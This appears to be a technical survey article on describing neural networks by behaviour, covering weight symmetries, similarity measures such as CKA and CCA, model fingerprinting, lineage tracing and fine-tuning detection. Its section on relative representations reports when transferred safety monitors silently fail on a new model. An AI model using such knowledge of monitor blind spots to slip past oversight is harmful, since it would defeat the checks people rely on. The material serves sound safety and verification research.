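# Behaviour-based representations of neural networks for comparing models and detecting fine-tuning changes

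## Describing a neural network by what it does

A behaviour-based representation describes a neural network by what it does on a chosen set of inputs, called the probe set. The description is based on the answers the network gives, the probabilities it assigns, or the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It is usually a model vector, a list of numbers that stands for the whole model. Researchers use these representations to compare models, trace which model came from which, and find out what further training changed. They run every model under comparison on the same probe set, so a difference between two vectors cannot come from a difference in the inputs.

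### Layers, activations and logits

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs are the layer's activations, one for each neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of ways to compare networks. It collects the activations of one layer in a matrix $R$ with $N$ rows, one for each probe input, and $D$ columns, one for each neuron.

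In a language model the last layer produces logits, one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training sets the weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model, called the base model, further on new data and usually changes its weights only a little.

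### Why the weights are a poor basis for comparison

Since the weights fix everything a network does, comparing two networks by their weights looks like the natural choice. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the trouble. Let it take one number $x$ and compute

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,-x),\qquad y=3h_1+5h_2.$$

The network's weights, written as a list, are (2, −1, 3, 5). Swapping the two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list to (−1, 2, 5, 3). For $x=1$, the hidden activations are (2, 0) in the original network and (0, 2) in the swapped one, and both networks output 6. For $x=-1$, the activations are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both output 5. The two networks agree on every input, yet their weight lists differ in all four positions. The straight-line distance between the lists is about 5.1, while the length of either list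 is only 6.2, so by this measure the networks look almost unrelated.

According to *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), a network $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$ computes the same function when its weights are replaced by $(W_2P^{\top}, PW_1)$, where $P$ is any matrix that reorders neurons. This is because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, so $P^{\top}$ and $P$ cancel. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and *Model Merging* (2026) points out that the counts for separate layers multiply. Two independently trained networks can end up far apart in weight space while computing essentially the same function.

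Reordering is one of several ways to change a network's weights without changing its output. With the $\max(0,\cdot)$ function above, multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten also leaves the output unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list similar changes for most common components. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, one can apply an invertible matrix to one set of weights in an attention layer and cancel the effect with a matching change to another set.

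Weights are still useful for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. The fine-tuned model inherits the base model's neuron order, so the arbitrary differences in order that spoil comparisons between independently trained models do not arise. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) uses this to compute a lineage score without running either model. Against LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight language model from Meta, three documented derivatives scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336, while seven independently trained models of identical shape all scored within 0.00005 of zero. Ten models is a small sample, but the gap between the two groups is very large. For tracing ancestry among models whose weights are public, weights may well be better evidence than behaviour. However, the owners of many models keep the weights private, models of different architecture have no matching weights to compare, and a distance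 between weights does not show which questions two models would answer differently.

### What to record on a probe set

Text is the easiest thing to collect. It requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. It does need a translation into numbers, and the common tool is an embedding model, a separate network trained so that passages with similar meaning receive similar lists of numbers. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, put the same 10,000 prompts to 32 language models and turned each response into 4,096 numbers. Laid end to end, a model's embeddings make a model vector of some 41 million entries. For the distance between models $m$ and $m'$ they averaged over the prompts:

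$$D_{m,m'}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert E_m[i]-E_{m'}[i]\rVert_2$$

Here $E_m[i]$ is the embedding of model $m$'s response to prompt $i$. Because the method needs only generated text, the comparison could include closed models from the GPT and Claude families. However, random token sampling adds noise. Two runs of the same model produce different texts, so the formula puts the model at some distance from itself. The embedding model also determines which differences in wording count as large.

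Probabilities carry more. Suppose two models both answer "Paris", one with probability 0.99 and the other with 0.55, and each puts the remainder on "Lyon". Their most likely answers are identical, while their probabilities are far apart. The standard measure of that gap is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which comes to about 0.54 from the confident model to the hesitant one and about 1.39 in the other direction. To get a single symmetric number, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) calls access to such probabilities grey-box, and reported that many commercial services exposed them at the time, sometimes only for the few likeliest tokens. Raw logits need one precaution. Adding the same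 constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a comparison should remove that constant before it measures anything.

Reading activations requires white-box access to the running model. Two networks can have different activations but the same outputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that similar activations can also lead to different outputs, so neither kind of record can replace the other. Activations also depend on the order of the neurons. In the example of the swapped neurons, the input 1 produced (2, 0) in one network and (0, 2) in the other, so comparing activations position by position would show a difference that has no effect on behaviour.

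### Comparing patterns of distance

Neuroscientists had faced this difficulty earlier, because nobody can say which neuron in one person's brain corresponds to which neuron in another's, let alone to which unit of a computer model. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed measuring the distances between activity patterns within each brain or model and comparing those distances, which avoids the need to match individual neurons.

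*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the method in steps. The researcher records the pattern of activity that each stimulus evokes, then computes how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of stimuli, often as one minus their correlation. These values form the representational dissimilarity matrix, a table with the stimuli along both sides. The researcher then correlates the table from one brain or model with the table from another. The two-neuron network shows why this doesn't require matching neurons. The inputs 1, −1 and 2 give hidden activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 0). The Euclidean distances between these activations are 2.24, 2 and 4.12, and swapping the neurons doesn't change them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score, takes a similar approach by measuring how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs.

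Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, applied a similar manoeuvre to outputs. They wanted to know whether one image classifier derived from another, even when the first sorted everyday objects and the second sorted flowers. Two such models have different lists of labels, so their outputs are not comparable. Two outputs of the same model are. The method therefore runs each model on pairs of inputs $(x_i, x_i')$ and records how far the output moves within each pair:

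$$v_i=\mathrm{dist}\big(f(x_i),\,f(x_i')\big)$$

The resulting list is the model's decision distance vector, and the similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A decision distance vector resembles a dissimilarity matrix with only selected cells kept.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of pairs. Any competent classifier treats two photographs of cats alike, so ordinary images provide little evidence of whether one model was derived from another. Li and colleagues paired each ordinary image with an adversarial version, altered slightly to change the model's output as much as possible. Such inputs lie near the boundaries between a model's decisions, where each model has its own flaws, and a derived model tends to inherit them. When only one kind of input was used, correctness fell to 0.61 or 0.86 of its normal value, depending on the kind.

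ModelDiff was tested on 114 models and 144 pairs with a known link, such as fine-tuning, compression, or distillation (training a new network to imitate an old one). Each true pair was compared with 71 pairs in which an unrelated model replaced one member, and the test counted a success only when the true pair scored above all 71. ModelDiff succeeded on 132 pairs, or 91.7%. All twelve failures involved "stolen" models, networks of a different architecture that had learned only from the original's outputs. A comparison of activations could process the other 132 pairs and got 120 of them right. A weight-based method got 21.2% of the same pairs right, but it only counted layers with identical weights. Even light retraining of the whole network defeats that rule, so the result is weak evidence about better weight-based methods. ModelDiff's 91.7% also depends on full access to one of the two models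 to construct the adversarial images. Without that access, it got between 70% and 80% of pairs right. Its score also does not show which model in a pair came first.

### Tracing origin and detecting change

ModelDiff belongs to research on where a model came from, which needs descriptions that survive fine-tuning. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) says that an owner who suspects a competitor of serving a modified copy needs inputs that meet two conditions. Every modified copy must give the same answer as the original (robustness), and independently trained models must give a different one (uniqueness).

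A customer who wants to check that a hosted model is still the one they approved needs inputs that are sensitive to small changes in the model. *VerIDeep* (2018) searches for inputs whose outputs change as much as possible when the weights change slightly, so that a handful of queries can reveal tampering. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) observes that a small change to a model leaves its predictions on most ordinary inputs unchanged. Its method therefore adjusts images until the model's probabilities are nearly even across the possible labels, so that a slight shift in the weights is enough to change the predicted label.

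Let $v$ be the model vector, $f$ a base model, $f'$ a fine-tuned version and $g$ an unrelated model. Tracing origin requires the distance from $v(f)$ to $v(f')$ to be small compared with the distance from $v(f)$ to $v(g)$. Detecting change requires the first distance to be large compared with the noise, which is the distance between two measurements of $f$. One vector can serve both purposes if fine-tuning moves it by more than the noise but less than the distance between unrelated models. Probe sets built for only one purpose are not designed to keep the movement within this range. With VerIDeep's inputs, a harmlessly fine-tuned copy could look like an unrelated model, and with a perfect ownership fingerprint, a tampered copy would look intact.

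*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods for tracing a model's origin on 48 models derived from six base families. The white-box methods identified the right base model every time, while two black-box methods scored 52.1% and 58.3%. These scores are not directly comparable, because the white-box score is the rate of correct identification and the black-box score is the rate at which a model returned a secret answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also reports, citing an earlier comparison, that black-box methods are less reliable, and attributes this to the randomness of outputs. That explanation is plausible, but the 48-model test cannot separate the effect of randomness from the effect of the different tasks.

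### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof about a measure holds for every network that meets its assumptions. For example, reordering neurons never changes a dissimilarity matrix, and no experiment is needed to confirm this. If two models differ only in ways that by construction cannot affect a measure, adding probe inputs will not reveal the difference. Theory does not settle whether fine-tuning in practice produces such differences.

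To find out what changes a model vector, researchers have to fine-tune a model and measure the result. In a controlled experiment, they have the base model, know what they taught the new one, and can train more copies without the key part of that training, so they can attribute a change in the vector to a cause. ModelDiff's success rate could be measured only because Li and colleagues built the 144 links themselves. The conclusions apply only to the kinds of training the experimenters tried. For example, ModelDiff would have looked flawless if Li and colleagues had left out stolen models.

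Surveys of public models are much broader but have weaker labels. When the same team ran ModelDiff on 35 models from Android apps, they had no record of where the models came from and could only check that those with "MobileNet" in their file names were close to one another. Documentation sometimes provides this information. In *One Token Is Enough*, the nearest neighbour of a model came from its documented family for 59.5% of 163 models, against 18.4% by chance. Models in the same family evidently tend to produce similar outputs. But they may share training data, architecture and developers as well as ancestors, and a survey cannot show which of these caused the similarity. Qiao and colleagues are similarly cautious about the trends over time in their own data, which they describe without claiming to prove a cause.

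Monitoring a deployed model means sending it the same probe set repeatedly. With enough repetitions to estimate the noise, this can establish that the service's outputs changed between two dates. Outputs alone may not show whether the provider fine-tuned the model, replaced it, rewrote the hidden instructions that accompany each query or altered the sampling settings. VerIDeep's customer has an intact copy of the model and can compute the correct outputs from it, whereas most users of a commercial service have only the answers they saved earlier.

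## Theory: which differences between two networks should not count

Anyone comparing activations has to choose which differences to ignore. For example, reordering a layer's neurons does not change the network's output, so few researchers want a measure that is affected by it. A measure is invariant to a transformation if the transformation leaves its value unchanged. A measure cannot detect changes to which it is invariant, and researchers disagree about how much invariance they want.

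### From reordered neurons to any linear map

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same probe set, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column shifted to average zero. The table lists standards of sameness from strictest to loosest. Each row also permits every change in the rows above it.

| $Y$ counts as the same as $X$ after | Formula | What still makes a difference |
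|---|---|---|
| reordering the neurons | $Y=XP$, where $P$ reorders columns | how each single neuron responds |
| rotation or reflection | $Y=XQ$, where $Q^{\top}Q=I$ | distances between inputs |
| rotation and uniform scaling | $Y=\alpha XQ$, where $\alpha>0$ | ratios of those distances |
| any invertible linear map | $Y=XA$, where $A$ has an inverse | which patterns over the inputs a weighted sum of neurons can produce |

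*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes one-to-one matching of neurons as the most stringent notion of similarity. A looser notion also ignores rotations, which mix the responses of different neurons. If one neuron responds to cats and another to cars, a 45-degree rotation makes both neurons respond to both subjects but leaves the distance between every pair of inputs unchanged. That difference matters to a researcher who studies single neurons, but not to one who studies how the layer arranges its inputs.

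The same paper requires the permitted transformations to form a group, so the inverse of any permitted transformation and the combination of any two must also be permitted. Without this condition, the distance from $X$ to $Y$ could differ from the distance from $Y$ to $X$.

### CCA, SVCCA, Procrustes distance and linear CKA

In canonical correlation analysis (CCA), one chooses a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and another of the neurons in $Y$ so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the probe inputs. One then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the smaller layer, with $p$ neurons, has no directions left:

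$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i),\qquad \bar\rho=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

The mean correlation $\bar\rho$ is 1 when each layer is an invertible linear map of the other. Such a map cannot lower the score, because the weights $w_i$ and $v_i$ can be chosen to cancel it.

CCA gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones, so small disturbances in the low-variance directions can distort its result. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first keeps only the directions of greatest variance, enough to account for a fixed share of the total, and then applies CCA to them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) notes that SVCCA is therefore invariant to a linear map only if the map does not change which directions are kept.

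The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the straight-line distance that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) counts it as an advantage that this is a true metric. It is symmetric, and going by way of a third network never shortens the distance between two others. In this form the distance depends on the overall size of the activations. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) also gives an angular version, which does not:

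$$\cos\theta=\max_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\frac{\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}YQ)}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

Linear CKA needs no search for a rotation:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The numerator equals the overlap between two tables, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, each containing the dot products between one layer's activations for every pair of inputs. Rotating the activations does not change these dot products, and the denominator removes the effect of overall scale. CKA therefore compares how two layers arrange the same inputs, much as neuroscientists compare dissimilarity matrices.

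Procrustes distance aligns neurons, but it is closely related to measures that compare dot-product tables. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) explains that the Procrustes distance between normalised activations equals a known distance between these tables. The paper also proves that this distance and the average difference between decoders' readouts from the two layers bound each other, which gives the geometric measure a practical meaning.

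### Four points, stretched

Suppose four probe inputs give a two-neuron layer the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Tripling the first neuron's activations turns them into (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). For CCA the change does not exist, since a weight of one third on the first neuron undoes it, and both correlations equal 1. For linear CKA the three matrix products are diagonal, with entries (2, 2) for $X^{\top}X$, (18, 2) for $Y^{\top}Y$ and (6, 2) for $Y^{\top}X$, so

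$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{6^2+2^2}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{18^2+2^2}}=\frac{40}{51.2}\approx0.78.$$

The next table sets this stretch beside two milder changes to the original points.

| Change to the four points | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Procrustes angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotation by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| both axes tripled | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0° |
| first axis tripled | 1 | 0.78 | 2.83 | 26.6° |

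The unscaled Procrustes distance is larger for the uniformly enlarged copy than for the distorted one, so a comparison of layers with different typical activation sizes should use the angle or normalise first. If the distance ignored only the order of neurons, the rotation would count as a difference too, with a distance of 1.53.

SVCCA gives 1 for all three changes. It differs from CCA when one network has its first axis tripled and another has its second axis tripled. The tripled axis then carries 90% of the variance in each network. With a cut-off of 85%, SVCCA keeps only the first axis of one network and the second axis of the other. These axes are uncorrelated, so SVCCA gives 0, while CCA still gives 1 and linear CKA gives 0.22.

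### Rotation or any linear map?

The argument for the loosest standard is that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear change to the activations. That layer multiplies the activations $X$ by its weights $W$. If $X$ becomes $XA$ and $W$ becomes $A^{-1}W$, the product is still $XW$, so everything downstream stays the same. Rescaling one neuron of the two-neuron network described earlier is one such change. Linear CKA can score the original and rescaled networks as different even though they give the same output for every input.

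Kornblith and colleagues still reject the loosest standard. They prove that if two layers each have at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs, and the activations have full rank, then any measure invariant to invertible linear maps gives both layers the same score against any third layer. This happens because, with so many neurons, some linear map always turns one set of activations into the other. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a CCA comparison on 1,000 prompts would not show whether two layers are similar, though using more prompts solves this problem.

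Kornblith and colleagues' other objection applies however much data is available. It concerns gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which networks learn. In a linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Stretching an axis therefore changes what the model learns first and, if training stops early, what it learns at all, while rotating the inputs changes neither. For deeper networks whose random starting weights favour no direction, rotating the activations used for training leaves the distribution of training paths unchanged, but an arbitrary linear map can change it. They add that networks trained from different random starts develop similar dominant directions, so the relative lengths of the axes carry information that CCA discards.

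They do accept invariance to uniform scaling. But they cannot add invariance to the rescaling of single neurons, because any invertible linear map is a rotation, then a rescaling of the axes, then another rotation. A measure that ignores both rotation and separate rescaling therefore ignores every invertible linear map, so there is no consistent option between the last two rows of the first table.

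The training argument is strong for questions about learning, such as whether two random starts led to the same solution, but weaker for comparing two finished networks. A network with a stretched layer followed by a compensating one still works, even if gradient descent would seldom have produced it and would train it differently from then on. Controlled tests have also shown practical failures in CKA.

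Both camps may disregard too much when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because the two models start from the same neurons in the same order. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared such pairs at several levels of strictness. It correlated each neuron with its counterpart, searched for the best rotation, computed linear CKA, and checked whether each token kept the same nearest neighbours. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers left the overall geometry intact but rearranged local neighbourhoods. After prolonged training, individual neurons had also drifted. Linear CKA alone would have missed both changes. Supervised fine-tuning appeared to change the representations at every level, though the benchmark comparison contained four reinforcement-learning pairs and only one supervised pair.

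### What the outputs fix about the internals

The most precise argument for linear invariance comes from identifiability, the study of how much of a model's internals can be determined from its outputs. In the last layer of a language model, the activations for an input $x$ form a vector $f(x)$ of length $m$, and each token $y$ in the vocabulary has a vector $g(y)$ of the same length. The token's logit is the dot product $f(x)^{\top}g(y)$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities as before.

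Replacing the activations $f$ with $Af$ and the token vectors $g$ with $A^{-\top}g$ leaves every dot product, and so every probability, unchanged. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) builds on an earlier proof that this is the only change that preserves the probabilities, apart from adding the same vector to every token vector. If two models $f$ and $f'$ give identical probabilities on all inputs, the differences between tokens' logits must be the same in both models. Taking $m$ such differences gives $m$ linear equations, whose solution is $f(x)=Af'(x)$. The proof requires diversity, meaning that the activations and the differences between token vectors must each span all $m$ dimensions, which requires a vocabulary larger than $m$. Language models with large vocabularies usually meet this size requirement.

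Identical outputs thus imply a CCA score of 1 at the last layer, while CKA could take a lower value. Separately trained models never agree exactly, however, so Nielsen and colleagues asked what follows if they nearly agree. They measure the gap between two models by their logits $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$, after shifting each list of logits to average zero:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert_2^2$$

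Their theorem gives a floor under the mean canonical correlation between the last-layer activations:

$$\bar\rho\big(f,f'\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

The number $\mu_m$ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their $m$ main directions, and the theorem assumes that it is above zero. For $m=2$ and a squared logit distance of 0.2, the correlation is at least 0.9 if $\mu_2=1$. If $\mu_2=0.1$, the lower bound is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem can therefore be uninformative for a model whose logits vary little along one of these directions, however much they vary along the others.

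A CCA score of 1 does not imply that two networks' outputs agree. Nielsen and colleagues give examples in which the score is 1 for both the activations and the token vectors, but the probabilities differ because the linear maps relating them do not match. They therefore define a second dissimilarity. They build a linear map $A$ from the two models' token vectors, measure how far $f(x)$ lies from $Af'(x)$, and average over all the ways to build $A$. This dissimilarity is zero exactly when the output distributions are equal, and it is small when the logit distance is small. The result requires a stronger form of diversity, in which every choice of $m$ token differences spans the space.

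### Why a small KL divergence guarantees little

KL divergence weights the difference in each token's log-probability by the token's probability, so unlikely tokens hardly count. Suppose two models choose between two tokens, and the first gives the rarer token a probability of $10^{-6}$ while the second gives it $10^{-12}$. The KL divergence from the first model to the second is only about 0.000013, but the gap between the two logits is 13.8 larger in the second model. In earlier work, several of the same researchers constructed pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence whose activations no linear map could bring close together.

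The logit distance controls KL divergence, since $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is always at least twice as large. Nielsen and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction for models that never make a token too unlikely. If both models give every token a probability of at least some $\tau$ between 0 and 1/3, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}$$

If only one model meets the condition, a weaker version of the bound still applies. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/128,256 and the factor in front of $d_{\text{KL}}$ is at least 71 million. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound is of no use in practice. They also show that its dependence on $\tau$ is nearly the best possible and that using the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead does not improve it. Closeness on maps of public models that estimate KL divergence from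 log-likelihoods is therefore evidence about likely outputs but only weak evidence about internals.

Nielsen and colleagues then trained students to imitate teachers, some by minimising KL divergence and others by matching logits. On synthetic images of birds, the teachers recognised the species with 91% accuracy, and a linear classifier could recover attributes such as crest colour from their activations with 92% accuracy. The KL-trained students recognised the species with 93% accuracy, but a linear classifier could recover the attributes from their activations with only 6% accuracy, compared with 3% for guessing. For the students trained on logits, attribute accuracy was 72% or 75%, depending on the loss. Mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.42 for the KL-trained students and 0.99 for those trained on logits.

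The contrast is large and held across 25 teacher-student combinations. It doesn't quite isolate the effect the theorem describes. On this dataset the logit-trained students were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so part of the difference may come from how well each objective trained. The experiments used small image models and synthetic data, and the theory covers only the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues say that other measures may suit other purposes, and that logits for very unlikely tokens may be mostly noise.

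### Similar for whom? Usable information

The dispute over invariance can be restated as a question about who is going to use the activations. A later layer that can apply any linear map will not notice a stretch, while a user who can only rotate will. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this precise. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors and define the usable information in activations $Z$ about a target $Y$ as the drop in the best achievable prediction loss:

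$$\text{usable information}=L_{\mathcal V}(\text{without }Z)-L_{\mathcal V}(\text{with }Z)$$

Here $L_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest loss any predictor in $\mathcal V$ can reach when predicting $Y$. Suppose $Z$ is two random bits and $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The bits determine $Y$, but a linear predictor cannot beat guessing, so the linearly usable information is zero.

Representational similarity is then the share of variance in one network's activations that a permitted map can reconstruct from the other's. One has to compute it in both directions and keep the lower value, because one layer can contain everything in another and more. Adding permitted maps never lowers the score. Permitting only rotations gives Procrustes analysis, and permitting any linear map with a constant shift gives ordinary regression.

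Two networks are functionally similar if their activations serve a task equally well. The usual test is stitching, which means training a small map from network 1's activations to network 2's and passing the result through the remaining layers of network 2. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if stitching increases the loss, the increase equals the usable information about the task that network 2 has and network 1 lacks. If two networks can reconstruct each other's activations perfectly with maps from $\mathcal V$, and $\mathcal V$ is closed under composition, the networks are functionally similar on every task that the input determines. The converse is false, because two classifiers can agree on every label while discarding different irrelevant details of the image.

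Almudévar and Ortega checked these claims on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also met this threshold. In fully connected networks, the reconstruction score for rotation with uniform scaling tracked linear CKA closely ($R^2=0.937$) and SVCCA less well ($R^2=0.650$). They attribute SVCCA's weaker result to its variance cut-off, but it may also be partly due simply to SVCCA disregarding stretches, which this reconstruction score penalises. They did not test transformers or pairs with different types of architecture, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

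Similar activations don't imply that further training will have similar effects. The update to a model's last layer depends on the activations multiplied by the errors in the output, but measures such as CKA use only the activations. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that two tasks can share identical activations and still require updates at right angles. One experiment kept the prompt fixed and changed the token that served as the label. Activation similarity identified the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 66.7% for a measure that included the errors.

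### Relative representations

CKA and CCA each reduce a comparison to a single score. A relative representation keeps a full vector for each input, in coordinates that different networks share. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced the method. One chooses $k$ anchor inputs $a_1,\dots,a_k$, runs them through the network, and describes every other input $x$ by its similarity to each:

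$$r(x)=\big[\cos(h(x),h(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(h(x),h(a_k))\big]$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations, and the cosine depends only on the angle between two activation vectors. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles, so they do not change $r(x)$. Stretching a single axis does change it. For example, tripling the first axis raises the cosine between an input at (1, 1) and an anchor at (1, 0) from 0.71 to 0.95. According to the 2022 paper, other similarity functions would give $r(x)$ other invariances.

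Because coordinate $i$ refers to anchor $i$ in every network, a component trained on one network's relative representations can be used on another's without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports such transfers between networks with different random initialisations, architectures and, when the anchors are translated, languages.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, October 2026) tested whether the method could carry an activation monitor from one language model to another. An activation monitor is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about its behaviour, such as whether a reply is unsafe. Ordinary monitors depend on one model's neurons, and they performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B,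 even though the two models have the same width and depth.

For the anchored version, they joined the activations from all layers into one long vector and measured its angle to each of 300 or 600 anchors. They trained a monitor on one model, froze it and applied it to another. This required running the anchors through the new model once, but no labelled examples. When there were several source models, they used the monitor that transferred best among them. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

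| What the monitor predicts | Ordinary monitor, same model | Anchored monitor, same model | Anchored monitor, from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct option, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| correct option, MMLU (two choices) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| eventual success on a maths problem | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

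On the maths problems, the transferred monitor did as well as one trained on the target model's own labelled data. Results like this are good evidence that separately trained language models arrange some task-relevant information in the same way, apart from differences that roughly preserve angles.

The exceptions matter to anyone relying on a transferred monitor. On TruthfulQA, every monitor transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, although one trained on that model worked well. On maths, monitors transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had an AUC of about 0.52, while those trained on the model itself reached about 0.785. Both models contained the information, but the transferred decision rules did not match how they represented it. Bakker and Louizos have no dependable way to predict such a failure, so an operator without labelled data from the new model would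 not know that the monitor had stopped working. The AUC also somewhat understates how much performance the safety monitors lost in transfer, since the loss was larger when they could raise false alarms on only 10% of harmless cases.

Fine-tuning affected the monitors less than a change of model did. Bakker and Louizos trained safety monitors on two Qwen2.5 models and then fine-tuned the models on examples of refusals. The anchored monitors that used all layers kept more of their accuracy than ordinary ones did. This stability is useful in a monitor, but anyone using the same coordinates to detect fine-tuning would first have to check that fine-tuning changes them enough to be detectable.

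## Theory: how faithfully a vector of answers tracks a model

CKA and relative representations need a model's activations. Users of a closed model have only its text, which varies from run to run, so researchers have tried to prove that a vector built from text still reflects how the model behaves. The data kernel perspective space (DKPS) and *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) both embed models' answers to a shared probe set. DKPS maps a whole collection of models together, while *LLM DNA* computes each model's vector separately.

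### Building the data kernel perspective space

*Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026) builds the map in four steps, using $n$ models, $m$ prompts and $r$ answers from each model to each prompt.

1. Embed every answer, and average the $r$ embeddings for each model and prompt.
2. Stack the averages for model $i$ in a matrix $\bar X_i$ with one row per prompt.
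3. Compute the distance between every pair of models:

$$D_{ii'}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\lVert \bar X_i-\bar X_{i'}\rVert_F$$

4. Apply multidimensional scaling, which finds $n$ points in $d$ dimensions whose distances match $D$ as closely as possible. The point $\hat\psi_i$ is the vector of model $i$.

The classical form of multidimensional scaling squares every entry of $D$, subtracts the row and column averages (the job of the matrix $H$ below) and multiplies by minus one half:

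$$\hat B=-\tfrac12\,H D^{\circ 2} H$$

If the distances fit some arrangement of points exactly, $\hat B$ contains the dot products between those points, measured from their centre. Its $d$ largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors give the coordinates. For two models at a distance of 2, $\hat B$ has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and the models are placed at 1 and −1. Rotating or reflecting the map fits the distances equally well, so only the distances between points are meaningful.

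### How many answers the map needs

With few answers per prompt, the averages in $\bar X_i$ are noisy. Let $\psi_i$ be the vector that model $i$ would have if the averages were exact. In *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) proved that the distances between estimated vectors approach the distances between the exact ones as $r$ grows. They proved this only along some subsequence of sample sizes, because the scaling step can have several best solutions. The result requires the variance of the embedded answers, averaged over prompts and divided by $r$, to go to zero. Since embeddings have bounded length, this holds whenever $r$ grows without bound, however fast the numbers of prompts and models grow.

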